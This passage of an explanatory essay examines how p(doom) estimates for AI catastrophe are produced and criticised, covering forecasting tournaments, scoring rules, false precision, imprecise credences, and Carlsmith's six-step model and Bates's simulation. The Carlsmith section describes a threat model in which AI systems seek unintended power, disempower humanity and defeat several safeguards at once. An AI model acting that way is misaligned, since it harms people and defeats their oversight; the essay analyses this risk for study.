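It is much harder to find 300 suitable events. They have to be independent, because asking whether the same pandemic will reach each of 300 towns is nearly the same as asking one question. They also have to resolve soon and resemble extinction from AI closely enough for the result to carry over. We could easily collect rare events such as floods, bankruptcies and freak election results, and forecasters who did well on them would have shown that they can use very small probabilities sensibly. But they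 might still say 1% for AI because they misunderstand AI, and we couldn't tell that from their record on floods.

Smaller differences also require many more events. We would need about 30,000 events to tell one in 10,000 from one in a million in the same way. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose letting forecasters practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where researchers could create as many rare events as they liked. They admit that decades of research have shown that skills are hard to transfer from one kind of problem to another.

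Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Under the log rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability risks an infinite penalty, while one who gives 1% to an event that never happens loses almost nothing. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range.

Under a proper scoring rule, though, the best answer is the average of the range, weighted by how plausible each value is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is one in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1%. Their best report is

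0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.1%

This average of 0.1% is a thousand times higher than the value the forecaster finds most plausible, but ten times lower than the top of their range. Across many such cases, about 0.1% of the events would happen, so the average isn't an exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the average in a footnote and suggest that the median may be closer to what we mean by a person's true belief. A reader who sees only "0.1%" can't tell whether the forecaster thinks the risk is about that size or sees a small chance that it is much larger.

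### Scoring people before the outcome

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions, rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a version with separate teams, in which each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, each person can best predict the others' forecasts by looking for it too.

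Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021 they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for accuracy under the Brier rule, a second could win it for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win it by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. On a second measure, which also used people's stated ranges, the second group did slightly worse than the first but still beat the third.

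The experiment shows that people will make an effort to predict what good forecasters will say, and that this improves their own forecasts when good forecasters know something. Superforecasters probably do know something about June temperatures and oil prices. We can't infer from the experiment that predicting their views on extinction also brings people closer to the truth.

The method can also reward people for agreeing on a bad answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues give an example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody could gain by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to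 do it too, but only if they expect everyone who does it to reach the same number. In the 2022 tournament, people still gave very different numbers for AI risk after months of work.

A second study in the same paper shows how agreement can hide an error. In August 2020, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how many American lives 13 policies against COVID-19 would save. They ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83. They also forecast total deaths, and their combined medians were too low. The median for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, though usually not by much.

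Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not "knave-proof", because friends on different teams could agree on their answers in advance. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, adds that skilled forecasters may be better at colluding than the ordinary participants in the first study. People can also confuse a prediction of other people's opinions with a probability of the event. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of its regular expert panel, after readers found an error of this kind in it.

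Honest participants could still converge on a number for the wrong reason. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public. Anyone in a similar tournament can start from 0.38% or 3%, change it slightly and expect to score well. Forecasts might then move closer together with each tournament, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

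## Is a single percentage falsely precise?

False precision means stating a number more finely than its basis supports. Critics who call a p(doom) falsely precise may mean that it has too many digits, that it needs an interval around it, or that it hides how little evidence the speaker has. Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the others. Rounding 11.3% to 10%, for example, removes digits but doesn't add an interval or show how much evidence the speaker has.

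### How many digits?

In physics, the error bar determines how many digits to report. We reported g as 9.811 ± 0.026 m/s², and it would have been silly to write 9.81134, because the extra digits are far smaller than the uncertainty. A p(doom) has no error bar, so we need another way to tell whether its digits carry information. One way is to round many forecasts and see whether they become less accurate.

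Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The forecasts came from 1,832 people and covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and rescored the forecasts.

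They chose the number of bins to match the ways intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Seven bins match a list of phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain". Three match "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, so they rounded every forecast above 67% to 83.3%. Two match expressions such as "we judge", which mean only that something is probably true. The table shows how much each rounding worsened the average Brier score.

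| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15% |
| Everyone | 1.9% | 12% | 31% |
| Superforecasters | 40% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look enormous partly because their scores were so good before it. The study used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2. On that scale, someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 7.1%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, raises the score to 0.0051, which is nearly 13 times worse but still excellent. The median loss for superforecasters with seven bins was only 10%. Still, rounding made every group less accurate, so the digits it removed carried some information.

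Scott Alexander goes further in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He cites studies in which events that superforecasters call 23% likely happen closer to 23% of the time than to 20%. Friedman and colleagues found only that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 bins of probability, each about nine percentage points wide. Their test was deliberately conservative and may have missed finer distinctions, but it doesn't show that a forecast of 23% is more accurate than one of 20%.

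The psychologist Barbara Mellers, who worked on the study, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real". But she said that in geopolitical forecasting, expressing probabilities in words or in too few categories makes forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lose the most accuracy.

These results don't necessarily apply to p(doom). People made the forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and no question took several years to resolve. Most of the argument about p(doom) also concerns probabilities in the lowest of the seven bins, 0 to 14%, which includes LeCun's 0.01%, both of the 2022 tournament's medians and the median AI researcher's 10%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the forecasts in this bin made the mean Brier score slightly worse but the median slightly better. With log scores, rounding improved both the mean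 and the median. But the researchers had to replace forecasts of 0 with 1% to avoid infinite penalties, so their log scores are of little use for judging probabilities below 1%.

Extra digits also can't correct an estimate that is badly wrong. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain than You Think* analysed more than 60,000 probability judgements by national security officials from over 40 countries and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. If events that an official calls 90% likely happen only 70% of the time, it hardly matters whether the official writes 90% or 92%. The difference between 2% and 3% is trivial compared with the 600,000-fold drop in the college graduates' median when the institute changed the question's format and added examples.

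The mean of 14.4% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey exactly describes the respondents' answers. It is falsely precise only if a reader takes it as a measurement of the danger.

Rounding can also distort a small probability. Rounding the superforecasters' 0.38% to 0.4% changes it by about 5%, but rounding it to the nearest whole percentage gives zero, which is a different claim. Words can be too coarse in the same way. The lowest category in the official American guidelines for intelligence analysts, "remote", goes up to 5%, so it would include both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

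Vague words have misled readers before. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report later said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

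### An interval around a credence

Suppose we measure a doorway as 82 cm wide and want to get an 81 cm wardrobe through it. If our standard uncertainty is 0.2 cm, the wardrobe will almost certainly fit. If it is 2 cm, there is about a 31% chance that it won't. The central estimate is the same in both cases, so we also need the uncertainty to decide whether to hire a removal van.

A credence in a yes-or-no event works differently. Suppose Ruth is sure that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, while Omar thinks it equally likely that the risk is 0 or 20%. Omar's credence in a catastrophe is

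0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

So Ruth and Omar should both pay up to 10p for a bet that returns £1 if the catastrophe happens, assuming they could collect the winnings. The spread in Omar's beliefs doesn't affect the price, because the bet has only two outcomes and he gives each the same probability as Ruth does.

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who both worked on the rounding study, apply this reasoning to intelligence reports in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. They argue that we can always condense a range of probabilities into a single, clearer number. We can't do this with the doorway, because the range of possible widths affects whether the wardrobe fits.

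Omar is uncertain about what the right probability is, which decision theorists call second-order uncertainty. This is harder to interpret than uncertainty about a width, because we could find the width of the doorway with a better tape, but we won't learn whether the risk had been 10% or 20% from whether humanity survives. Alexander complains that "meta-probabilities" of this kind aren't well defined outside a few toy examples.

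His complaint is fair if somebody writes "10% ± 5%" and can't say what would make the figure 5% or 15%. But Omar may think that advanced AI is equally likely to be easy or hard for people to control, and that the risk is zero if it is easy and 20% if it is hard. The two ends of his interval then correspond to two ways the world could be, and we can look for evidence about which one we are in.

The spread would also affect their predictions if the event could happen many times. For 1,000 pumps of a new design, Ruth would expect about 100 to fail, whereas Omar would expect either none or about 200. Humanity can go extinct only once, so this difference doesn't help us there.

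### Which 10% would new evidence change?

Suppose researchers invent a test of whether people can control advanced AI. It gives a warning 80% of the time if control is hard and 20% of the time if control is easy. If the test gives a warning, Omar's credence that control is hard rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and his credence in a catastrophe rises to 0.8 × 20%, or 16%. If there is no warning, it falls to 4%. Ruth is certain that the risk is 10%, so she stays at 10% either way.

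Philosophers call this a difference in resilience. A credence is resilient if new evidence would change it little. Ruth's 10% is completely resilient to this test, but Omar's is not. Before the test, Omar thinks a warning is 50% likely, and the average of 16% and 4% is 10%. He therefore knows that his figure will probably change, but he has no reason to raise or lower it yet.

The economist John Maynard Keynes drew a related distinction in his *Treatise on Probability* of 1921. He argued that new evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but always adds to what he called the weight of the evidence. Suppose one engineer has seen 1 pump out of 10 fail, and another has seen 100 out of 1,000. Both estimate a 10% risk of failure, but the second engineer's evidence has much more weight. If each then sees one more pump fail, the first engineer's estimate jumps to 2/11, or 18%, while the second's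 rises only to 101/1,001, or 10.1%.

Weight and resilience usually go together, as they do for the engineers, but not always. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, asks whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. We have almost no evidence about this, but 50% is clearly the right credence, and it is resilient in practice because nobody is going to find out the answer. Conversely, a doctor with a lot of evidence about a patient may change a diagnosis completely after one decisive scan.

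Ruth's estimate could also be resilient because she is stubborn. The estimates of AI risk in the 2022 tournament were resilient, but the two groups still disagreed by a factor of eight. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters' estimates depend strongly on their initial beliefs, because there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind about AI doom. A figure that stays the same for years may therefore rest on very little evidence.

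### Ranges without weights

Omar is less certain than Ruth, but his credence is just as exact. He gets precisely 10% because he considers the two possibilities precisely equally likely. Some philosophers think evidence can be too poor to justify even that judgment.

Elga, a philosopher at Princeton who disagrees with them, gives a good example of what they have in mind. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? We have no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to appeal to. It seems wrong to answer 54%, 18% or 91%.

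An imprecise credence represents belief by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. For the toothpaste, it might be everything from 10% to 80%. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that an exact probability is sometimes "unwarranted and arbitrary" given the evidence. The statistician Peter Walley thought the most important reason for using ranges was a lack of information. James Joyce, who gave the accuracy argument for consistent credences, thinks that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence". The philosopher Mark Kaplan calls the demand for exact credences "the sin of false precision".

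They all think that even a being with unlimited intelligence would be wrong to settle on one number if it had the same evidence about the bag, so their objection is not just that people are bad at arithmetic.

We can picture an imprecise credence as a committee whose members each have an exact credence. If their credences range from 10% to 80%, they will all agree to buy a bet that pays £1 if the next object is toothpaste for 5p, and to sell it for 90p. At 50p they will disagree, and many supporters of imprecise credences think it is then rational either to take the bet or to leave it.

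A range would let a person say "somewhere between 1% and 20%" about AI without pretending to know how likely each value is. But the ends of the range need justification. If the evidence doesn't support exactly 10%, it is unlikely to support a boundary at exactly 1%. Some philosophers reply that the ends should be vague too, which is reasonable but makes the range harder to use.

A very wide range is also hard to change. Suppose the committee's credences in doom run from 0.01% to 99.99%, and it then sees evidence that is four times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' theorem moves the lower end to 0.04% and the upper end to 99.9975%, so the range is almost as wide as before. The same evidence would move a person's credence from 10% to 31%.

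### Elga's two bets

Elga accepts that imprecise credences are natural in cases like the stranger's bag, but he objects that nobody can explain how a perfectly rational person would act on them. He imagines two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Take bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Take both | Win $5 | Win $5 |
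| Take neither | $0 | $0 |

Someone offers you bet A and then, immediately after, bet B. You know in advance that both offers are coming, you learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about money. It makes no sense to refuse both bets, because taking both would leave you $5 better off whatever the weather. You could still reasonably take just one, since you might be so sure of rain that you prefer bet B alone.

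A person with an exact credence p in H never makes this mistake. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars on average, so it is attractive if p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, so it is attractive if p is above 40%. Every value of p makes at least one of them attractive.

Suppose your credence spans 10% to 80%. Bet A has an expected value of $12.50 at one end of the range and −$5 at the other, while bet B has expected values of −$7.50 and $10. If you may refuse any bet that some credences in your range favor and others oppose, you may refuse A and then B, even though accepting both would guarantee you $5.

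Levi accepts this result and thinks it would be too rigid to require people to use the same probability for both decisions. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who would take neither side of a bet at 1:2 odds. Seidenfeld didn't know whether refusing both sides was cowardly, but he was sure that "cowards may be rational". Elga can only ask his readers to imagine someone refusing both bets and agree that something has gone wrong.

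Other supporters of imprecise credences look for a rule that would prevent you from refusing both bets. The simplest is to bet according to the midpoint of the range. For a range of 10% to 80%, the midpoint is 45%, and both bets are attractive at that credence. But a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga doubts that evidence too poor to support a credence of exactly 45% can support a price of exactly $45.

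A second proposal is that refusing bet A should narrow your range to 60–80%, which would make you want bet B. Elga objects that your opinion about the weather would then depend on what you had done, not on evidence. By the same rule, putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain.

You could also keep your beliefs as they are and plan to take bet B if you refuse bet A. Or we could say that each refusal is reasonable on its own, but refusing both bets is not. Elga answers both suggestions with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. She considers bet B in two situations, one where she has just refused bet A and one where she was never offered it. She could win or lose the same amounts from bet B in both, so he thinks rationality must make the same demands on her. He considers a rule against breaking plans about as plausible as the superstition against breaking mirrors.

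Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks Elga's argument falls short.

I think the most important fact is that Sally knows about both bets from the start, so she can treat them as a package, which every member of her committee values at $5. She fails only if she forgets this when she considers bet B on its own. It is still disputed whether a perfectly rational person may look back in this way, but an ordinary person can avoid the loss by writing down the first decision.

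Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't favour any particular p(doom), because he allows that the same evidence may permit several different exact credences.

### Separating likelihood from confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, uses one scale for how probable a finding is and another for how well supported it is. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high". Low confidence in a finding therefore doesn't mean it's improbable.

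The IPCC judges confidence by the quality of the evidence and by how far experts agree. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* that the two don't always go together. For example, climate scientists base their estimates of future sea levels on detailed simulations, but those who use different models or data often get substantially different results.

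American intelligence agencies also have separate terms for probability and confidence, but they often mix them up. In a 2017 assessment, the CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Russia had interfered in the presidential election to help Donald Trump, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable or the evidence for it was weaker.

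The difference can affect a decision. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a building at al-Kibar in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme. "Of course it is," he recalled saying. But his analysts couldn't find the other facilities such a programme would need, so he gave the judgement with low confidence. Bush decided not to attack, partly because he thought he couldn't justify an attack without better evidence.

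Friedman and Zeckhauser divide "confidence" into three parts. The table applies their division to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

| Part of confidence | What it describes | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of evidence | How far the estimate rests on evidence about this case and not on prior beliefs | Poor, with no past cases and no tested model |
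| Range of reasonable opinion | How widely defensible estimates differ | Wide, with the middle half of AI experts in the 2022 tournament between 0.25% and 12% |
| Responsiveness to new information | How much the estimate would change with further study | Apparently small, since months of argument changed few minds |

The last row is similar to resilience, but it also depends on what evidence people can realistically collect. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that some very speculative questions, such as whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, score well on it because more research is unlikely to change anyone's answer soon. A single label of "low confidence" would not show how stable these answers are.

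The search for Osama bin Laden shows why someone might want to know all three. In the autumn of 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and he asked them to find out more. By the spring they had no practical way left to do so. Their estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%, and Obama said the discussion confused him. The evidence was still circumstantial and his advisers disagreed, but waiting was no longer likely to produce better information, so he ordered the raid.

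Obama had treated the odds as a coin flip. Friedman argued that this gave too much weight to the lowest and least credible estimates (KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014)). He would have preferred a single weighted average of the advisers' views, followed by a separate statement of how confident they were in it.

An average is less helpful when people disagree as much as they do about AI. If we give equal weight to LeCun's 0.01% and Yudkowsky's 95%, we get about 47.5%, which both would reject. To choose better weights, we would need to know why they differ. Obama got a reason he could use when he asked why one CIA official said 95% and another said 60%. The second explained that his experience with the mistaken reports of Iraqi weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

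Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether professionals pay attention to such distinctions. They gave 223 students at the National War College, mostly mid-career military officers, three imaginary decisions, including a raid to rescue hostages. They varied the probability that the hostages were in the building (60% or 75%) and, separately, what the description said about the evidence, the disagreement among analysts and the value of further investigation. Each of these affected the students' answers. The prospect of learning more had its largest effect on whether they wanted to wait, as it should. The experiment suggests that a busy reader can use more than one number, though it doesn't show that the students made better decisions.

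### What a fuller p(doom) would include

Suppose an AI researcher says, "My p(doom) is 3%." We can rewrite this using the tournament's definition of extinction and its figures for AI experts. The rest of the statement is invented:

> I think there is a 3% chance that AI will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by the end of 2100. This figure takes into account the chance that nobody builds advanced AI. I have little direct evidence, and the figure depends mostly on my judgement. Half of the AI experts who have considered the question carefully give figures between 0.25% and 12%. I think there is a 20% chance that by 2030 we will have a reliable way to tell when an AI system is deceiving us. If we do, I will lower my figure to 1%. If we don't, I will raise it to 3.5%.

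On the IPCC's scales, the 3% estimate would be "very unlikely" with low confidence. Those words are easier to remember, but they would also fit an estimate of one in a million, so the researcher should keep the 3%. The researcher has no reason to write 3.0%, or to add "± 2%" without saying what the 2% means. 0.25% and 12% describe how much experts disagree, and 1% and 3.5% describe how far the researcher expects the estimate to move.

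We can also check whether the statement is consistent. The two future figures, weighted by their probabilities, should average out to the present one:

0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 3.5% = 3%

If the researcher had promised to stay at 3% without a lie detector and fall to 1% with one, the weighted average would be 2.6%, and they should already be reporting 2.6%. This check can't show whether 3% is a good estimate. But someone who disagrees can now ask why detecting deception would remove most of the risk, or why a lie detector is only 20% likely by 2030, and the researcher will have to answer with reasons about AI.

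## Can the probability be calculated from a model?

People who can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe may find it easier to estimate the probability of each step leading to one. Multiplying those probabilities gives a p(doom) that a critic can examine one term at a time, as with the pendulum formula. But the result still depends on how those probabilities were obtained.

### Carlsmith's six steps

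Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that by 2070 AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. He was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks. He divided the path to catastrophe into six steps and gave each one a probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

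| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand power, and outperform the best humans at skills such as science, strategy or persuasion | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
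| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, apparently without publishing new probabilities for the steps.

He gave reasons for each number, so a reader can dispute any one of them. For example, he put the fifth step at only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from humanity losing control of its future. He also invited readers to replace his forecast of AI progress with their own. A reader who is now certain of the first step can change its 65% to 100%, which raises the result to 7.9%.

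The result is very sensitive to small changes in the factors that all go in the same direction. Carlsmith doesn't do this calculation, but if we lower every factor by a fifth, so that 65% becomes 52% and so on, p(doom) falls to 0.8⁶, or 26%, of its former value, which is 1.3%. If we instead raise the first five factors by about 15%, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, it doubles to 10.4%. Few people could say whether their credence in one of these steps is 40% or 46%, but raising five of the factors by that proportion is enough to produce a revision as large as Carlsmith's.

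Carlsmith's own tests, with low and high values for the steps, gave results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He wanted readers to hold the numbers "very lightly", and offered them mainly because a phrase such as "significant risk" would make it harder to disagree productively.

### Linked steps and missing routes

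We can multiply the probabilities of separate steps only if each one already takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose three steps all depend on whether AI is easy or hard to control, and we think both equally likely. If control is hard, each step has an 80% chance of happening. If it is easy, each has a 20% chance. Considered alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the actual probability that all three happen is

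0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%

The first answer is too low because it leaves out what we would learn from each step. If the first step happens, we should suspect that control is hard and give the second step a probability of 68%. If the second step also happens, we should give the third 76%.

Carlsmith asks for conditional probabilities, so his multiplication is correct. But he warns that people may fail to imagine how much the earlier steps would change their minds, and so give probabilities that are too low for the later steps.

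Ignoring a link can also make the result too high. If a trillion-dollar disaster frightened governments into banning the most dangerous systems, the fourth step would make the fifth less likely. Carlsmith thinks this reaction is plausible and mentions that nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors.

The number of steps may also affect the result. Many people are reluctant to give any uncertain claim more than 90%. Somebody with this habit can't get a p(doom) above 53% with six steps, or above 28% with twelve, whatever they believe about AI. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this does little to remove the bias, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to make the versions agree.

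Another error is to leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore calls his product a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for routes that don't fit his steps. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon. If a second, independent route also had a 5% chance, the total risk would be 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

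Someone who tries to avoid these problems by estimating p(doom) in one go may make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things have to happen first. Carlsmith partly shares this worry. His whole scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he tried to allow for the chance that the general picture is wrong.

### Bates's simulation

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued that people who multiply single numbers in this way overestimate the risk. Bates wrote the essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable fund, offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Bates searched two online forums for models of AI catastrophe with a probability for each step, and found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it with different numbers.

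Bates then asked people interested in AI risk for their own probabilities and got 42 responses, 14 of them from people who considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates assumed in the survey that somebody would invent human-level AI, and so dropped Carlsmith's first step, but added a step to exclude disasters in which people deliberately order an AI to do harm. The average answers to the six questions were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%.

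Bates then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. For each of the six steps, the computer picked one survey answer at random, perhaps Anna's for the first step and Bob's for the second, then multiplied the six answers together. The simulation produced 5,000 values for the risk, one per repetition. About half were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. The headline figure was 1.6%.

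The results cluster near zero because one low probability makes the whole product low, and the other steps can't raise it because no probability can be more than 100%. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the result stays at 1.3% even if the sixth step is certain.

However, random sampling doesn't lower the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. If the computer draws the six answers independently, the mean of the products should be close to the product of the means, which is 18.7% (Bates describes it loosely as around 15%). The 1.6% is a geometric mean. To calculate it, Bates converted each of the 5,000 probabilities to odds, so that 20% became 1 to 4, or 0.25. Bates then took the 5,000th root of the product of these odds and converted it back into a probability.

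Critics objected that a geometric mean doesn't give the odds at which we should bet. Imagine a game that we have either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, and we think both equally likely. It pays $80 if we win and costs $20 if we lose. Our overall chance of winning is the arithmetic mean, 25%, so we can expect to gain

0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5

The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to only 9%. At that probability we would expect to lose $11, so we would wrongly refuse to play. Omar, who thought the risk from AI was equally likely to be 0 or 20%, would have a p(doom) of zero by this method instead of 10%.

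The geometric mean makes more sense if 1% and 49% are two people's estimates of the same chance. Some forecasters use it by default to combine the views of equally well-informed people, though others disagree. Bates's numbers did come from people with different opinions, and Bates thought the choice of average mattered less than the whole distribution.

But Bates also concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. This treats the 5,000 results as possible worlds, and if they are, the arithmetic mean is the right average for betting. If they are rival opinions, the geometric mean is easier to defend, but then the simulation can't be used to infer what kind of world we probably live in. The simulation also creates opinions nobody holds, by combining Anna's view of one step with Bob's view of another. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when the steps are linked.

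The spread of the results measures how much the 42 people disagreed. Bates acknowledges this and says the headline figure is really about what people in this community believe. If 42 physicists had filled in the survey instead, the distribution might have been quite different, though nothing about AI would have changed.

### How errors multiply

We can see how uncertainty builds up in a product without running a simulation. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so we can combine the uncertainties in these logarithms in quadrature, as we did for the pendulum.

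Suppose we multiply six independent factors, and each is uncertain by a factor of two. By this we mean that its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ln 2, or 0.69, so that the true value has about a 68% chance of lying between half and twice our estimate. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the product is

√6 × 0.69 = 1.70

and e^1.70 is about 5.5, so the product is uncertain by a factor of 5.5. This is less than 2⁶, or 64, because some of the errors will probably cancel. If one mistaken assumption affected all six factors equally, nothing would cancel, and the uncertainty really would be a factor of 64.

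The mean of the product is also larger than its median, by a factor of

e^(1.70² / 2) ≈ 4.2

If the median is 0.1%, the middle 68% of the distribution runs from 0.018% to 0.55%, but the mean is 0.42%. A few high values raise the mean a lot, and low values can't offset them because none is below zero. Two people could therefore agree on every input and still report 0.1% and 0.4%, if one gave the median and the other the mean.

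This calculation is only approximate for probabilities, and works best when they are small. Carlsmith's 65%, 80% and 95% can be halved but not doubled, because a probability can't exceed 100%, so wide uncertainty about his steps would leave more room for error below his estimates than above them.

### Aliens and reactors

Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake wrote down in 1961 to estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy whose signals we could detect:

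N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of suitable stars that form each year, f_p is the share of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets for each star with planets. The next three factors are the share of those habitable planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligence, and the share of those that send out signals. L is the number of years the signals last.

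Astronomers have since found thousands of planets around other stars, so they can estimate the first factors from observations. But they know of only one planet with life, so they can't tell whether life starts on most habitable planets or on one in a billion. If f_l is uncertain by a factor of 1,000 and everything else combined by a factor of two, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 1,035. Removing the smaller uncertainty would only reduce this to 1,000.

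Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that the average number of civilisations can be high even if there is a good chance that we are alone. Bates explains this with an example from Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and makes either 10 billion alien civilisations or none. The average is 5 billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

The example applies only partly to p(doom). N is a count, and we can't work out the probability that there is at least one civilisation from an average count of 5 billion. Carlsmith's model outputs a probability, so we can average it directly, as Omar did.

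Reactor engineers use a similar method, called probabilistic risk assessment, with better inputs. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's event trees start with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. Its fault trees start with a failure and work backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

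In a simple example with invented numbers, a reactor's cooling pipe bursts about once in 1,000 years. Either of two backup pumps can then cool the reactor, but each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the reactor overheats about once in 10 million years. But if both pumps need the same power supply, which fails one time in 1,000, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. The reactor then overheats about once in 900,000 years, or 11 times as often.

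Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pump fails without data from meltdowns, by starting the pump many times or looking up the records of similar pumps. But they can overlook a power supply that several parts share, so good data on the parts don't guarantee a good estimate for the whole reactor.

Jackson and colleagues point out that the method works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail. This is much harder for an AI system that people use for almost anything and whose mistakes may be hard to notice. Carlsmith adds that an AI system that sought power, unlike nuclear contamination, might work to defeat several safeguards at once, so we couldn't treat their failures as independent in the calculation.

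### What can anyone measure about AI?

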